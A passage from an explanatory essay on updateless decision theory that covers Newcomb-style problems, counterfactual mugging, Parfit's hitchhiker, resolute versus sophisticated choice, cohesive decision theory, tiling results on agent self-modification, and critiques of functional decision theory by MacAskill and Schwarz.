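2. If the predictor leaves the box empty, the agent can prove that too. It finds no proof of either of the top two outcomes, then proves that taking both boxes leads to $1,000, so it takes both.
3. The predictor can prove steps 1 and 2 with a short proof. It concludes that the agent will take both boxes and leaves the opaque one empty.

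When the post swaps the two proof systems and search limits, the same algorithm succeeds. The agent can then prove that it takes one box if and only if the predictor finds a proof that it does. From this it proves that taking one box leads to $1,000,000, and the predictor fills the box.

A commenter on the post notes that in the failing version, the agent cannot prove from its own axioms that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so one might defend taking both boxes. The commenter is still worried that the agent proves taking one box would yield nothing and finds no proof that it would yield $1,000,000.

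*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) avoids the trap by having the agent choose earlier. The agent runs for a short time, chooses a policy for using whatever it works out later, and then keeps to it. The predictor can simulate this short first stage but not the rest, so its prediction depends on the policy, and the best policy takes one box. If the predictor fills the box whenever it estimates at least a 95% chance that the agent will take only that box, the agent can do slightly better by taking one box with a probability just above 95%. The box is then always full, and the agent takes the extra $1,000 nearly 5% of the time, which adds almost $50 to its average.

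Demski calls the method a dirty trick because it works only if the agent chooses its policy after its beliefs have become sensible but before it learns what the predictor will do, and he has no general rule for finding that moment. Still, the agent can see the appeal of taking one box without caring about any other branch, because before it simulates the predictor, it can expect to get the million itself.

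### Paying on both sides of the coin

In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, which Chris Leong and a LessWrong user called cousin_it devised independently, Omega tells the agent how a fair coin landed and asks for $100 on either side. It then pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. With a perfect predictor, the four policies give:

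| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on both sides | +$9,900 | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Pay only on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

This amounts to two counterfactual muggings, one for each side of the coin. Switching from refusing to paying on heads costs the agent $100 if the coin lands heads and gains it $10,000 if it lands tails. That raises the average by $4,950, whatever the agent would do on tails. An updateless agent therefore has the same reason to pay as before, but this time it ends up $9,900 richer however the coin lands.

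An agent that considers only the branch it is in, and treats its choice in the other branch as independent of its current one, refuses to pay whichever way the coin lands and gets nothing. It reasons that paying would cost it $100 without affecting whether it receives the $10,000. Leong argues that this undermines the main objection to paying in counterfactual mugging, which is that a branch the agent knows did not happen is irrelevant to its choice. If ignoring the other branch costs the agent $9,900 however the coin lands, it looks like a bad general rule.

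However, an agent can pay here for a purely selfish reason. It may recognise that it would reason the same way on heads as on tails, and infer that if it pays now, it would also have paid on the other side, and so will get $10,000 in its own branch. The same reasoning leads to cooperation in the twin prisoner's dilemma. It gives no reason to pay in ordinary counterfactual mugging, because nothing the agent would have done on heads can bring it money on tails.

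Leong accepts that paying in his problem does not commit an agent to paying in counterfactual mugging. To weaken the link between the agent's answers on heads and tails, he suggests raising the price on tails to $200, so that the two situations differ. Paying on both sides would then yield $9,900 on heads and $9,800 on tails. The agent could no longer simply assume that its answers match, although it might still expect them to, since both prices are tiny compared with the prize. The example shows that an agent must consider what it would do in a branch that did not happen, at least when that affects its own payoff, but not that it should accept a loss in order to do better in that branch.

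### A rescue that has already happened

In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, the agent has already received the gain when it is time to pay. In the version by Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a ride to the city if the agent will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She cannot enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

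Once in the city, CDT and EDT agents see nothing to gain by paying. They know this about themselves in the desert, so they cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them behind. Suppose she is right 99% of the time about payers and refusers alike:

| Policy | Driver judges correctly (99%) | Driver is mistaken (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in the city | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | −$10,990 |
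| Refuse in the city | −$1,000,000 | $0 | −$990,000 |

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is the same problem as the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, in the variant described earlier, where the predictor predicts what the agent would do on seeing the second box full. The figures support this. If we add the $1,000,000 that survival is worth and the $1,000 that the hitchhiker has in the bank, the averages in the table become $990,010 and $11,000, the same as for the transparent boxes with a 99% accurate predictor.

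Yet many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this is because death in the desert is vivid in one story and the visible money in the other, or because refusing to pay the driver means betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that such intuitions are too sensitive to framing to settle much. This counts equally against relying on the intuition to take both boxes and the intuition to pay the driver.

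Demski's labels fit these two problems a little awkwardly. Once the agent is in the city, paying brings it no further benefit, whereas in Agent Simulates Predictor the choice is better for the agent from then on. But the policy has already benefited this same agent, which is alive because the driver foresaw that it would pay. If the driver were never wrong, each policy would have only one branch, in which a payer would lose $1,000 and a refuser would die.

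In the 1% of cases where the driver is mistaken, a payer does far worse than a refuser. However, a misjudged payer dies in the desert, so it is never asked for money. A payer who reaches the city has been judged correctly, and in that branch its policy has left it $999,000 better off. In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, the agent handing over $100 is always in the branch where the policy loses.

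Small changes to the predictor's rule can change the case in which the agent gains. *Problematic Problems for TDT*, a 2012 LessWrong post about timeless decision theory (a forerunner of FDT), reports that Yudkowsky has described the transparent problem with an occasionally mistaken predictor as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Both problems require the agent to disregard something it sees. But in the variant used here, an agent that leaves $1,000 beside a full box gets the million in that same case, because of its policy.

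Suppose instead that the predictor, still 99% accurate, fills the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing that box *empty*. The best policy is then to take both boxes if the second is full and only the second if it is empty. This policy gets $1,001,000 in 99% of cases and nothing in the other 1%, for an average of $990,990. This is another form of counterfactual mugging, because an agent that sees an empty box must give up $1,000 for the sake of a gain in the branches where the predictor made no mistake.

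*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* gives an example similar to the hitchhiker. Someone builds an agent to plant flowers and runs it only after checking from its code that it will plant them. Planting leaves the agent worse off, but the agent prefers that to never having existed. Once running, the agent could avoid that loss by not planting, but it exists only because its policy was to plant.

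### Comparing the policies branch by branch

The table below compares the best policy in each problem with that of an agent that considers only its present branch and treats everything outside that branch as fixed. Every predictor is perfect, and the transparent-box problem uses the full-box rule.

| Problem | Policy | Payoff in each branch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Simulates Predictor | Take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
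| | Simulate, then take both | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Pay in the city | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| | Refuse in the city | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Transparent Newcomb | Take one box if it is full | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| | Take both if it is full | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Counterfactual prisoner's dilemma | Pay on both sides | heads +$9,900, tails +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| | Never pay | heads $0, tails $0 | $0 |
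| High/low card game | Conceal both cards | high −$0.25, low −$0.25 | −$0.25 |
| | Show a low card | high −$1.00, low $0 | −$0.50 |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pay on tails | heads +$10,000, tails −$100 | +$4,950 |
| | Refuse on tails | heads $0, tails $0 | $0 |

In the first four problems, the updateless policy does better in every branch, so the prior doesn't affect the ranking. Someone who thought the coin in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma was heavily biased should still prefer paying on both sides to never paying. In the card game and in counterfactual mugging, each policy does better in one branch, and which is better overall depends on the prior. Paying Omega would be the worse policy if heads had a prior probability below about 1%. If Bob's prior probability for a high card is 50% but Alice's is below 25%, concealing both cards is the worse policy according to Alice's prior.

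An agent can therefore do well in the first four problems and still refuse to pay Omega, without contradicting itself. Suppose it updates on facts that its policy could not have influenced, such as how a coin landed, but not on facts that its policy helped to determine, such as whether the driver stopped or the predictor filled the box. Suppose it also recognises when its answers in different branches come from the same reasoning. This agent takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem, pays the driver, and pays whichever way the coin lands in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. When the coin lands tails and Omega asks for $100, the agent takes tails as given and refuses because paying would leave it $100 poorer.

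Demski also thinks it quite possible to build a decision theory that handles all-upside cases without accepting mixed-upside ones, and says that an earlier proposal, asymptotic decision theory, did so. He doubts that any natural proposal would accept mixed-upside cases but fail to handle all-upside ones. Proof-based UDT looks like a partial exception. It can pay in counterfactual mugging with a physical coin, because it compares policies across both branches, but it fails in Agent Simulates Predictor, because it does not ignore the results of its own calculations.

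Demski also suggests that the two classes may need separate mechanisms. He hopes for a method with good general guarantees in all-upside cases, since the agent's gain there is more objective, and expects mixed-upside cases to need messier compromises. Good results with the boxes and the driver give little support to paying Omega, because in those problems the agent never loses money in one branch so that it would have gained in another. Paying needs a separate argument that the average across both sides of the coin still matters to an agent that has already seen it land tails.

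## Does consistency over time require keeping to the policy?

One argument for paying Omega is that the agent would have wanted to commit to paying before the toss. Suppose it learns the rules of counterfactual mugging before the coin is tossed and before Omega makes its prediction. At that point, a policy of paying on tails has an expected value of $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. A follower of CDT or EDT would therefore bind itself to pay, perhaps by signing a contract with a penalty for refusing. Without a contract, the same agent refuses once it sees tails. It rejects the policy it preferred earlier, even though its utilities have not changed and it has updated correctly. If it could have replaced its own decision theory before the toss, it would have chosen one that pays.

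*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) informally describes a UDT agent as doing what it would have wanted to commit to if it had considered that it might end up in its present situation. Such an agent should need no contracts. The paper also gives an example without Omega, the threat of nuclear retaliation. The threat prevents an attack only if the other side believes it, but once an attack has come, CDT and EDT advise against retaliating if doing so would leave the agent any worse off. Followers of either theory would therefore want a way to bind themselves beforehand.

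It is tempting to conclude that updateful agents are inconsistent over time. Whether they are depends on what they expect of themselves.

### Three ways to treat a plan one will want to drop

Philosophers and economists study such conflicts as problems of dynamic choice. In many of their examples, a person's preferences change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes someone who always plans to save for retirement but prefers a small indulgence whenever the time comes to put money aside. In counterfactual mugging, only the person's information changes. New information alone does not normally cause such a conflict, but it does here because of the predictor.

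The problem can be drawn as a tree that begins with the coin toss. The tails branch leads to a choice between paying (−$100) and refusing ($0). The heads branch contains no choice and ends in either $10,000 or nothing. An ordinary decision tree has a fixed amount at the end of each branch, but in this one the amount on heads depends on the choice the agent would make on tails.

A **naive** agent picks the plan that looks best at the start, without considering whether it will carry the plan out. It plans to pay, sees tails, reconsiders and refuses. A **sophisticated** agent works backwards from its last choice. It foresees that it would refuse on tails, so it never plans to pay, and it expects nothing on heads because Omega would predict the refusal. A **resolute** agent adopts the best plan and carries it out.

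| Agent | Plan before the toss | Action on tails | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Pay | Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Sophisticated | Refuse | Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Resolute | Pay | Pay | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |

The naive and sophisticated agents get the same money, but only the naive one abandons a plan. The sophisticated agent always predicts its own behaviour correctly, so it is dynamically consistent, yet it still refuses to pay. Consistency alone therefore does not require keeping to the policy. One could define consistency more strictly, as always acting as a resolute agent would, but that assumes the resolute action is the right standard, which is the point in dispute.

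The two refusers would behave differently if someone sold binding contracts before the toss. The sophisticated agent would buy one at any price below $4,950. The naive agent would see no use for one, since it expects to pay anyway.

Sophisticated choice can also lead to a worse outcome when no predictor is involved. Suppose a viewer now wants to watch one episode of a series this evening and would rather watch none than two, but knows that after the first they will want a second. A sophisticated viewer leaves the television off, even though both now and later they prefer watching one episode to watching none.

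*Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, an experimental study of people whose preferences are dynamically inconsistent, found that most subjects were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive, and that very few were sophisticated. This is evidence about how people deal with their own changes of mind, not about which way is rational.

### The case for being resolute

Edward McClennen, in work from 1990 onwards, and David Gauthier argued that resoluteness is part of being rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a rational agent follows the deliberation procedure that best serves its concerns, rather than always choosing the action that best serves them. That procedure sometimes requires the agent to keep to a plan after the reason for adopting it has gone.

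In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire offers you $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money arrives in the morning and you may keep it whether or not you drink, so by the afternoon, drinking would bring you only a day of illness. If you are confident now that you won't drink, you presumably cannot form the intention. According to Gauthier and McClennen, someone who did well to adopt the plan of drinking is rationally required to go through with it, so a rational person can form the intention and collect the money. Many philosophers find it absurd that drinking could be rational.

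Someone who accepts the argument about the toxin might still refuse to pay Omega. The person who drinks the toxin already has the million, and the hitchhiker who pays in the city has already been rescued, but the agent that sees tails has received nothing for its policy and never will.

Michael Bratman's defence of planning gives even less support for paying. He holds that a rational planner should generally avoid changing a plan in ways it will later regret. This explains why the saver should keep saving, since repeated exceptions lead to a retirement the saver will find unacceptable. But an agent that refuses to pay when the coin lands tails ends up $100 better off than if it had paid, and it is hard to see what the agent would regret.

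Bermúdez (2010) objects that the perspective from which resolute choice looks compelling is not the one from which the agent has to act. In Omega's game, the case for paying is easy to see before the coin toss, but the agent has to decide whether to pay once the coin has landed.

### Would the agent keep its own theory?

The sophisticated agent lacks self-endorsement, because it would change its decision theory before the toss if it could. Brian Skyrms raised the general question in 1982, pointing out that deciding which theory to use for a series of problems is itself a decision problem. One can apply a theory to that problem and see whether the answer is to use that same theory.

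Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, makes the test precise. He defines a comprehensive strategy as a function that assigns an available act to every decision problem. A decision problem consists of the agent's current beliefs, utilities and options. A theory recommends itself from a given set of beliefs and utilities if the strategies its followers carry out are among those it ranks highest. Meacham excludes agents who expect to update badly, change their utilities or stray from the theory, because they can prefer a different strategy through no fault of the theory. For example, someone who knows that a coin landed heads, but will forget this before betting on it, would rather be someone who always bets on heads.

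EDT fails the test even with these exclusions. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, its followers take both boxes, although before looking they expect a strategy of taking one to make them richer. Meacham also discusses a baseball example by Frank Arntzenius in which EDT leads to losses. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox, and a bettor must back one team in each of ten games:

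| Bet | Yankees win (90%) | Red Sox win (10%) | Average per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yankees | +$1 | −$2 | +$0.70 |
| Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 | −$0.70 |

Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether the bet will win or lose. An EDT bettor backs the Red Sox whichever it hears, because a winning bet on them pays $2 instead of $1 and a losing bet costs $1 instead of $2. It loses $7 on average over the series, whereas always backing the Yankees would have gained $7 on average. Before hearing the predictor, it would commit itself to backing the Yankees.

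CDT handles the baseball bets well but fails in a case called Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, the first being half the apple, the next a quarter, and so on, and offers them all to Eve one by one within two minutes. Each piece gives Eve utility equal to its size, but if she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. Taking any single piece adds to her total whatever she does about the others, because one piece cannot turn a finite number into an infinite one. So she takes every piece and ends up with 1 − 10, or −9. By CDT's own standard, a strategy of taking the first 100 pieces and then stopping is much better, with a value of almost 1. Eve does badly because she judges each act separately, not because she updates, since she faces no predictor and learns nothing unexpected about the offers.

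Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, argues that no theory that fails this test can be correct. Suppose such a theory were correct, so that it permitted exactly the options that are rationally permissible. Because it fails the test, it says that using it is impermissible. But it could never be irrational for an ideal agent to use a theory whose verdicts are all correct, so supposing the theory correct leads to a contradiction.

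A follower of CDT can reject the premise about ideal agents, using an example from Derek Parfit. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man expects the robber to kill them all even if he does, so he swallows a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time. Threats no longer work on him, and the robber has nothing to gain by staying. Taking the drug is rational, and nobody would call a theory wrong for recommending it. If it can be rational to make oneself irrational, a correct theory may sometimes imply that its followers should abandon it. The comparison is not exact, because Parfit's robber reacts to how the man reasons, while Omega reacts only to whether the agent would pay.

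Pettigrew's formal results do not settle the question in cases involving Omega either. He shows that expected utility theory recommends itself, while several rivals that treat risk or imprecise probabilities differently do not. But he uses Leonard Savage's version of the theory, which assumes that the states of the world are independent of the option chosen, and problems involving predictors violate that assumption. He also stresses that recommending itself is not enough to make a theory right, since a theory that permits every option does so too and is plainly wrong.

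The precommitment argument has a further gap, because agents that would abandon CDT or EDT would not necessarily adopt UDT. A CDT agent considers only what changing its theory would cause. Meacham notes that if the predictor in Newcomb's problem made its forecast before the agent was born, a CDT agent that could bind itself would still take both boxes. An EDT agent choosing a new theory would treat what it already knows as settled, so if it knew that the coin had landed tails, it would see no advantage in becoming an agent that pays. Each would switch to the policies that look best given its beliefs at the time of the switch, whereas UDT keeps to the prior. In Nesov's original problem, the agent hears of the game only after the coin has landed tails, so wanting to switch beforehand does not help it.

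### Doing what one would have bound oneself to do

Defenders of the standard theories can say that the agent's problem is that it cannot bind itself. Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued this in 2004 about Satan's Apple and similar cases. If Eve could irrevocably commit herself to taking a finite number of pieces, CDT would permit her to do so, and she would stay in Eden. They concluded that rational agents who cannot bind themselves will do badly in some situations. Meacham turns their view into what he calls the Binding Principle, under which a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves.

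Meacham rejects the principle because giving the agent extra options creates a different decision problem, and a theory's success in that problem does not excuse its failure in the original one. Omniscience would also help an agent, but nobody thinks a theory may therefore give bad advice to everyone who lacks it. He accepts a weaker principle, that one should not blame a theory for a result that no theory could avoid without binding. This principle does not help CDT or EDT, because other theories do avoid the result without binding.

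His example is cohesive decision theory, which tells an agent to perform the act it would have bound itself to perform, had it been able to. Write c₀ and u₀ for the agent's initial beliefs and utilities, and π for a comprehensive strategy. Its cohesive expected utility is

CoEU(π) = Σ c₀(w : π) × u₀(w), summed over all possible worlds w,

where c₀(w : π) is the initial probability of w on the supposition that the agent follows π. In the evidential version this is an ordinary conditional probability, and in the causal version it reflects what following π would bring about. The agent finds the strategy with the highest value and performs the act it prescribes for the current problem.

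Meacham's theory is very close to UDT 1.1. An agent following the evidential version pays Omega if it initially gave heads an even chance. As in UDT, the strategy takes what the agent has learned as an input, but the agent doesn't use that information to rank strategies. The main difference from Dai's theory is that Meacham's has no account of logical dependence between copies of an algorithm. His two versions belong with updateless EDT and updateless CDT in the grid by MacDermott and colleagues.

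Meacham admits that his theory has odd consequences. In one example, an alcoholic likes the atmosphere at the local bar but believes she will start drinking if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so under cohesive decision theory she should go, even though she will probably drink once she is there. Under EDT, which takes her likely lapse into account, she should stay at home. An agent that cannot rely on its later choices may do better by predicting them and planning backwards from there.

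### Why should a commitment nobody made be binding?

McClennen and Gauthier defend keeping to a plan that the agent has actually adopted. One can extend resolute choice to plans that the agent *would* have adopted if it had considered the matter earlier, and Meacham's theory likewise requires no actual plan, foresight or willpower. But an agent that first hears of Omega's game after losing the toss breaks no promise by refusing to pay, and it may reasonably ask why it should follow beliefs it no longer holds.

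Meacham thinks this complaint is hard to make compelling. If "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by current beliefs, the complaint assumes that the standard theory is right. If it means doing what cohesive decision theory prescribes, the agent is already acting reasonably by its current beliefs. If the question is why anyone should accept cohesive decision theory, he answers that we should accept a theory because its advice is intuitively correct. That test applies equally to both theories, but it does not show that the agent should pay. Intuition favours Eve taking only finitely many pieces of the apple, but many people also find it intuitive to take both transparent boxes and to leave the toxin alone.

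The reply also depends on which beliefs count as initial. Meacham finds it arbitrary to use the first beliefs the agent ever had. He prefers the beliefs the agent ought to have if it had no evidence, and also mentions the initial beliefs of an ideal agent in the same situation. On either of these last two readings, the agent may have to follow a policy based on beliefs it never held, which makes it harder to say that it once wanted that policy.

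Another reply is to give up the claim that paying is rational in the situation. On this view, decision theory is about what is best by the agent's present beliefs, and cooperating with one's past self is a separate principle. Hardly anyone denies that binding oneself in advance can be sensible, so an agent could make a general commitment now to always do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Suppose a predictor knows an embarrassing secret and will threaten to reveal it only if it predicts that the victim would pay $100 for silence. A person who has made the general commitment would not pay, so they never receive the threat, even if they had not thought about blackmail when they made the commitment.

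This reframing leads to much the same actions as FDT without requiring anyone to believe that they can change the past. It also makes paying Omega easier to understand as loyalty to an earlier self who took a good gamble and lost. But the commitment has to change what the person will do. A resolution to accept a grave loss for no further benefit may not do that, even though resolving to get up early sometimes works. The argument also covers only people who commit in time. For someone who has already seen tails, committing now costs $100 and gains nothing, so the agent in Nesov's problem still needs a reason to honour a commitment it never made.

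### What has been proved about self-endorsement

Supporters of UDT had long claimed that it endorses itself, but Demski and colleagues say they knew of no published theorem showing this before their March 2025 paper. Their wider aim is to learn which properties of an AI system would survive if the system could modify itself. They say a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them.

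In their model, some actions are self-modifications, which force the policy to contain particular entries. Each self-modification has a harmless double that looks the same from outside. For example, if the real action is a robot rewiring its circuits with a soldering iron, the double is the robot pretending to. One can work out a policy's effective behaviour by following through all the forced changes, then write down a policy that behaves the same way without self-modification.

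The result for UDT 1.1 needs only one assumption, called Policy Fairness, which is that a policy's expected utility depends only on its effective behaviour. Some such assumption is unavoidable, since an environment could otherwise punish agents merely for keeping their decision theory. Every self-modifying policy has an ordinary counterpart with the same effective behaviour and therefore, under Policy Fairness, the same expected utility, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

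Agents in this model judge every modification by the original prior, even after an observation. If an updateless agent could modify itself to refuse payment after seeing tails, doing so would be $100 better according to the updated probabilities. UDT 1.1 doesn't use those probabilities, so the change has no advantage by its standard. The theorem shows that UDT 1.1 meets its own standard at every stage, but not that the standard should stay the same after the toss.

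Demski and colleagues have a different complaint about the result. UDT 1.1 chooses the whole policy in a single calculation, so there is no later decision for the agent to trust. Any realistic agent must leave some decisions for later and trust itself to make them well without knowing what they will be. UDT 1.0 models this better because it chooses one entry of the policy at a time.

But UDT 1.0 can get stuck with a poor policy that no single change would improve, as when it asked for $10 on both sides of the coin instead of $20. Such an agent would have a reason to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent. Demski and colleagues' first theorem for UDT 1.0 excludes these cases by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its entries also looks at least as good as the agent's corresponding entry. They call this assumption bold and unjustifiable, since it amounts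 to the agent believing that its own decisions are good.

Their main theorem has the agent reason about its decision procedure instead. It allows only modifications that force a single entry at some other observation, where the forced action is not itself a modification. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Modifying itself is worth exactly as much to the agent as performing the harmless double, given that its policy already contains the forced entry.
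2. This is worth no more than the best pair of actions, one for the current observation and one for the other, where the current action is not a modification.
3. The agent expects to do at least as well if, at the other observation, it does "whatever belongs to the best pair", even if it does not know which action that is.
4. It is certain that this action is the same one UDT 1.0 would choose there anyway.
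5. It is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, so it already expects to take that action. An ordinary action at the current observation is therefore at least as good as the modification.

Steps 1, 3, 4 and 5 each rest on a separate assumption. The assumption in step 4 again excludes problems in which the agent fails to coordinate with itself. Demski and colleagues call the assumption in step 3 rather strong, comparing it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They also call the limits on self-modification severe, though they expect that someone could relax them considerably. An appendix proves a variant with slightly different assumptions about coordination and the value of the agent's later choices.

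Demski and colleagues describe all of these results as mathematical sketches. The main proof needs an agent that can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, which is difficult to allow without contradiction, and it leaves out the limits on how much any real agent can compute. For agents with such limits, they only conjecture that UDT 1.0 would endorse itself under suitable conditions. They would first need to work out what counts as an observation when an agent learns something just by thinking for longer.

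## Should a choice be judged by the average result of the policy behind it?

An agent that pays Omega after seeing tails knows that it will get nothing back for its $100. Critics conclude that it should keep the money, however valuable the policy of paying was before the coin toss, and some have built cases in which an agent loses far more than $100 by following the policy.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory (FDT) for a journal. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he describes someone with a ruinous secret who can keep it quiet by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and the victim will never face such a situation again. FDT recommends refusing, because blackmailers rarely threaten people who would refuse. Schwarz calls this insane because the victim already faces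 the threat and can no longer avoid it.

His case requires a blackmailer who predicts very accurately. Suppose the blackmailer makes a threat only after predicting payment, and exposure would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. A policy of paying costs about $1 on average, and a policy of refusing costs $1,000,000 times the error rate. Refusing is better on average only if the blackmailer is wrong less than about one time in a million. An updateless victim would pay a blackmailer who was 99% accurate.

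### A bomb in plain view

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a higher-stakes case in which an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left if and only if the simulation took Right. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying that she had predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never deal with a predictor again.

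Let D be the loss from burning to death, in dollars, and assume that an agent who finds Left empty takes it for free. The two policies for what to do on seeing a bomb compare as follows:

| On seeing a bomb | Predictor correct | Predictor mistaken | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | $0 | −D | −D ÷ 10²⁴ |
| Take Right | −$100 | $0 | about −$100 |

If death is as bad as losing $10 million, the policy of taking Left costs 10⁻¹⁷ dollars on average. Taking Left is the better policy unless death is as bad as losing more than about 10²⁶ dollars. An agent that would accept no risk of death to save $100 would choose Right even when judging by its prior, but few people refuse every such risk.

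An updateless agent therefore takes the box with the bomb in it. MacAskill considers this worse than anything CDT or EDT recommends. He proposes that a decision theory should at least satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain of its situation and of the outcome of each action should take the action with the highest utility. FDT violates this principle, and he concludes that the theory has little in its favour.

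His description doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees. Wei Dai pointed out in a comment on the critique that if the simulated agent sees an empty Left box, UDT gives the intuitive answer. The best policy is then to take Left when it is empty and Right when Left holds a bomb, since a bomb appears only if the predictor made a mistake. The objection therefore works only if the predictor tests how the agent reacts to a bomb. In that case, the problem is like the version of the transparent boxes in which the predictor asks what the agent would do on seeing an empty box.

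### What the defence assumes

Demski answered in another comment that the agent facing the bomb is like a gambler who took a good bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one and lost. He thinks anyone who states a decision problem should be able to say how agents come to be in it, which he calls the problem's construction. Bomb's description includes an error rate, which implies that things could have gone other ways, and Demski judges the agent by all the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

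The comparison with the gambler is weaker than it seems, because a gambler who has lost has nothing left to decide, while the agent in front of the bomb can still pay $100 to avoid it. Demski's reply relies on the prior still being the right standard, which is what MacAskill denies.

MacAskill also argues that this standard goes wrong in ordinary life. Suppose he expected, under his prior, to prefer avocado sandwiches, but he has since tasted both kinds and prefers hummus. Choosing by the prior would apparently mean choosing avocado. Demski convincingly answers that the policy with the highest ex ante value is to eat whichever sandwich one turns out to like, so choosing by the prior also means choosing hummus.

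The argument for one-boxing in *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a 2025 defence of FDT, also assumes that the agent and the predictor depend on the same decision procedure. MacAskill argues that most predictors would not work like this. In his example, Scots tend to take one box and the English two, and the predictor knows only where the agent comes from. FDT would then treat the prediction as merely correlated with the agent's choice and take both boxes, even though the appeal of taking one box does not seem to depend on the predictor's method.

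He also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two machines run the same algorithm. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign on positive results and leave it off negative ones. Whether it computes the same sums as ours depends on what people there take the sign to mean.

These two objections concern logical dependence, which is separate from updating. Demski says that for a single agent facing a tree of choices and chance events, one can define UDT's recommendation as the strategy with the highest expected utility, without any theory of logical dependence. CDT also requires the strategy to be best from each later point onwards, much as a sophisticated agent would.

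Dai concedes more than Demski does. If the simulation sees a bomb, anyone who sees one might be the simulation. A person who cares only about their own future could reason that taking Left makes no difference to them if they are simulated and kills them if they are real, so they should take Right. UDT cannot represent this kind of selfishness, because its utility function assigns values to whole histories of the world and does not mark any person in them as "me".

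Another commenter replied that, before looking, such a person would want to bind themselves to take Left. Dai agreed, but said he did not know how to answer someone who points out that they never bound themselves, unless one could show that their selfish values are mistaken. He thinks this matters less for an AI, since its designers need not give it such values.

### How should one keep score?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that FDT agents get more utility. Schwarz answers that this depends on how one measures it. Among people whom a blackmailer has already threatened, those who pay $1 do far better than those who refuse. FDT agents do better only if one also counts how rarely they are threatened. The question then becomes which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent, and the answer depends on the environment. If someone punished followers of FDT, for example, the engineer would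 be wise to choose a different rule.

A reader objected that the cases in which FDT does worse are impossible, since a perfect predictor would never threaten someone who would refuse. Schwarz replied that his predictors are fallible, so FDT agents do sometimes face these cases. He prefers to compare theories across many decision problems, "no matter how these problems came about". Selfish CDT agents generally do better on this test, though he admits he can't prove it is the right one. The test would count an agent facing the bomb as one case among others, whereas ex ante value gives that case a weight of one in a trillion trillion.

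The choice of measure also matters when a policy affects whether the agent exists. In another of his examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. So FDT tells him to have children. Among people who exist and face this choice, followers of CDT have much better lives. But FDT can do better on average if the average includes branches where the man was never born and counts them as worse than misery.

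### Are acts and policies answers to different questions?

Both sides of the dispute could be right about different things. MacAskill distinguishes a standard for right acts from a procedure worth following. In chess, the standard for winning is checkmate, but a good procedure for winning includes rules such as not bringing the queen out early. He reads CDT and EDT as standards for acts, and FDT mainly as a search for the best procedure, so he finds it odd to compare them as rivals.

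His alternative, global CDT, evaluates acts, characters and rules by what each would cause. On this view, it can be true both that someone in the desert should be the sort of person who pays the driver and that paying is the wrong act once they reach the city. *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* (2026) separates these questions more strictly, saying that decision theories are about which decisions are wise, not which dispositions to have or how to program an AI.

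Schwarz adds that an engineer could get much of the benefit of FDT by changing what the agent wants. A proud victim who would rather expose the blackmailer than pay will refuse to pay even if he follows CDT, and blackmailers will leave such people alone.

In a later essay, Demski argues against this division. He contrasts two ways to understand a decision theory. On the advice view, a theory is advice for an agent at a single decision-point, which consists of the agent's current beliefs, utilities and available actions. On the design view, a theory supplies a decision procedure, a function from decision-points to actions, and we test the procedure by seeing how well it performs in a problem.

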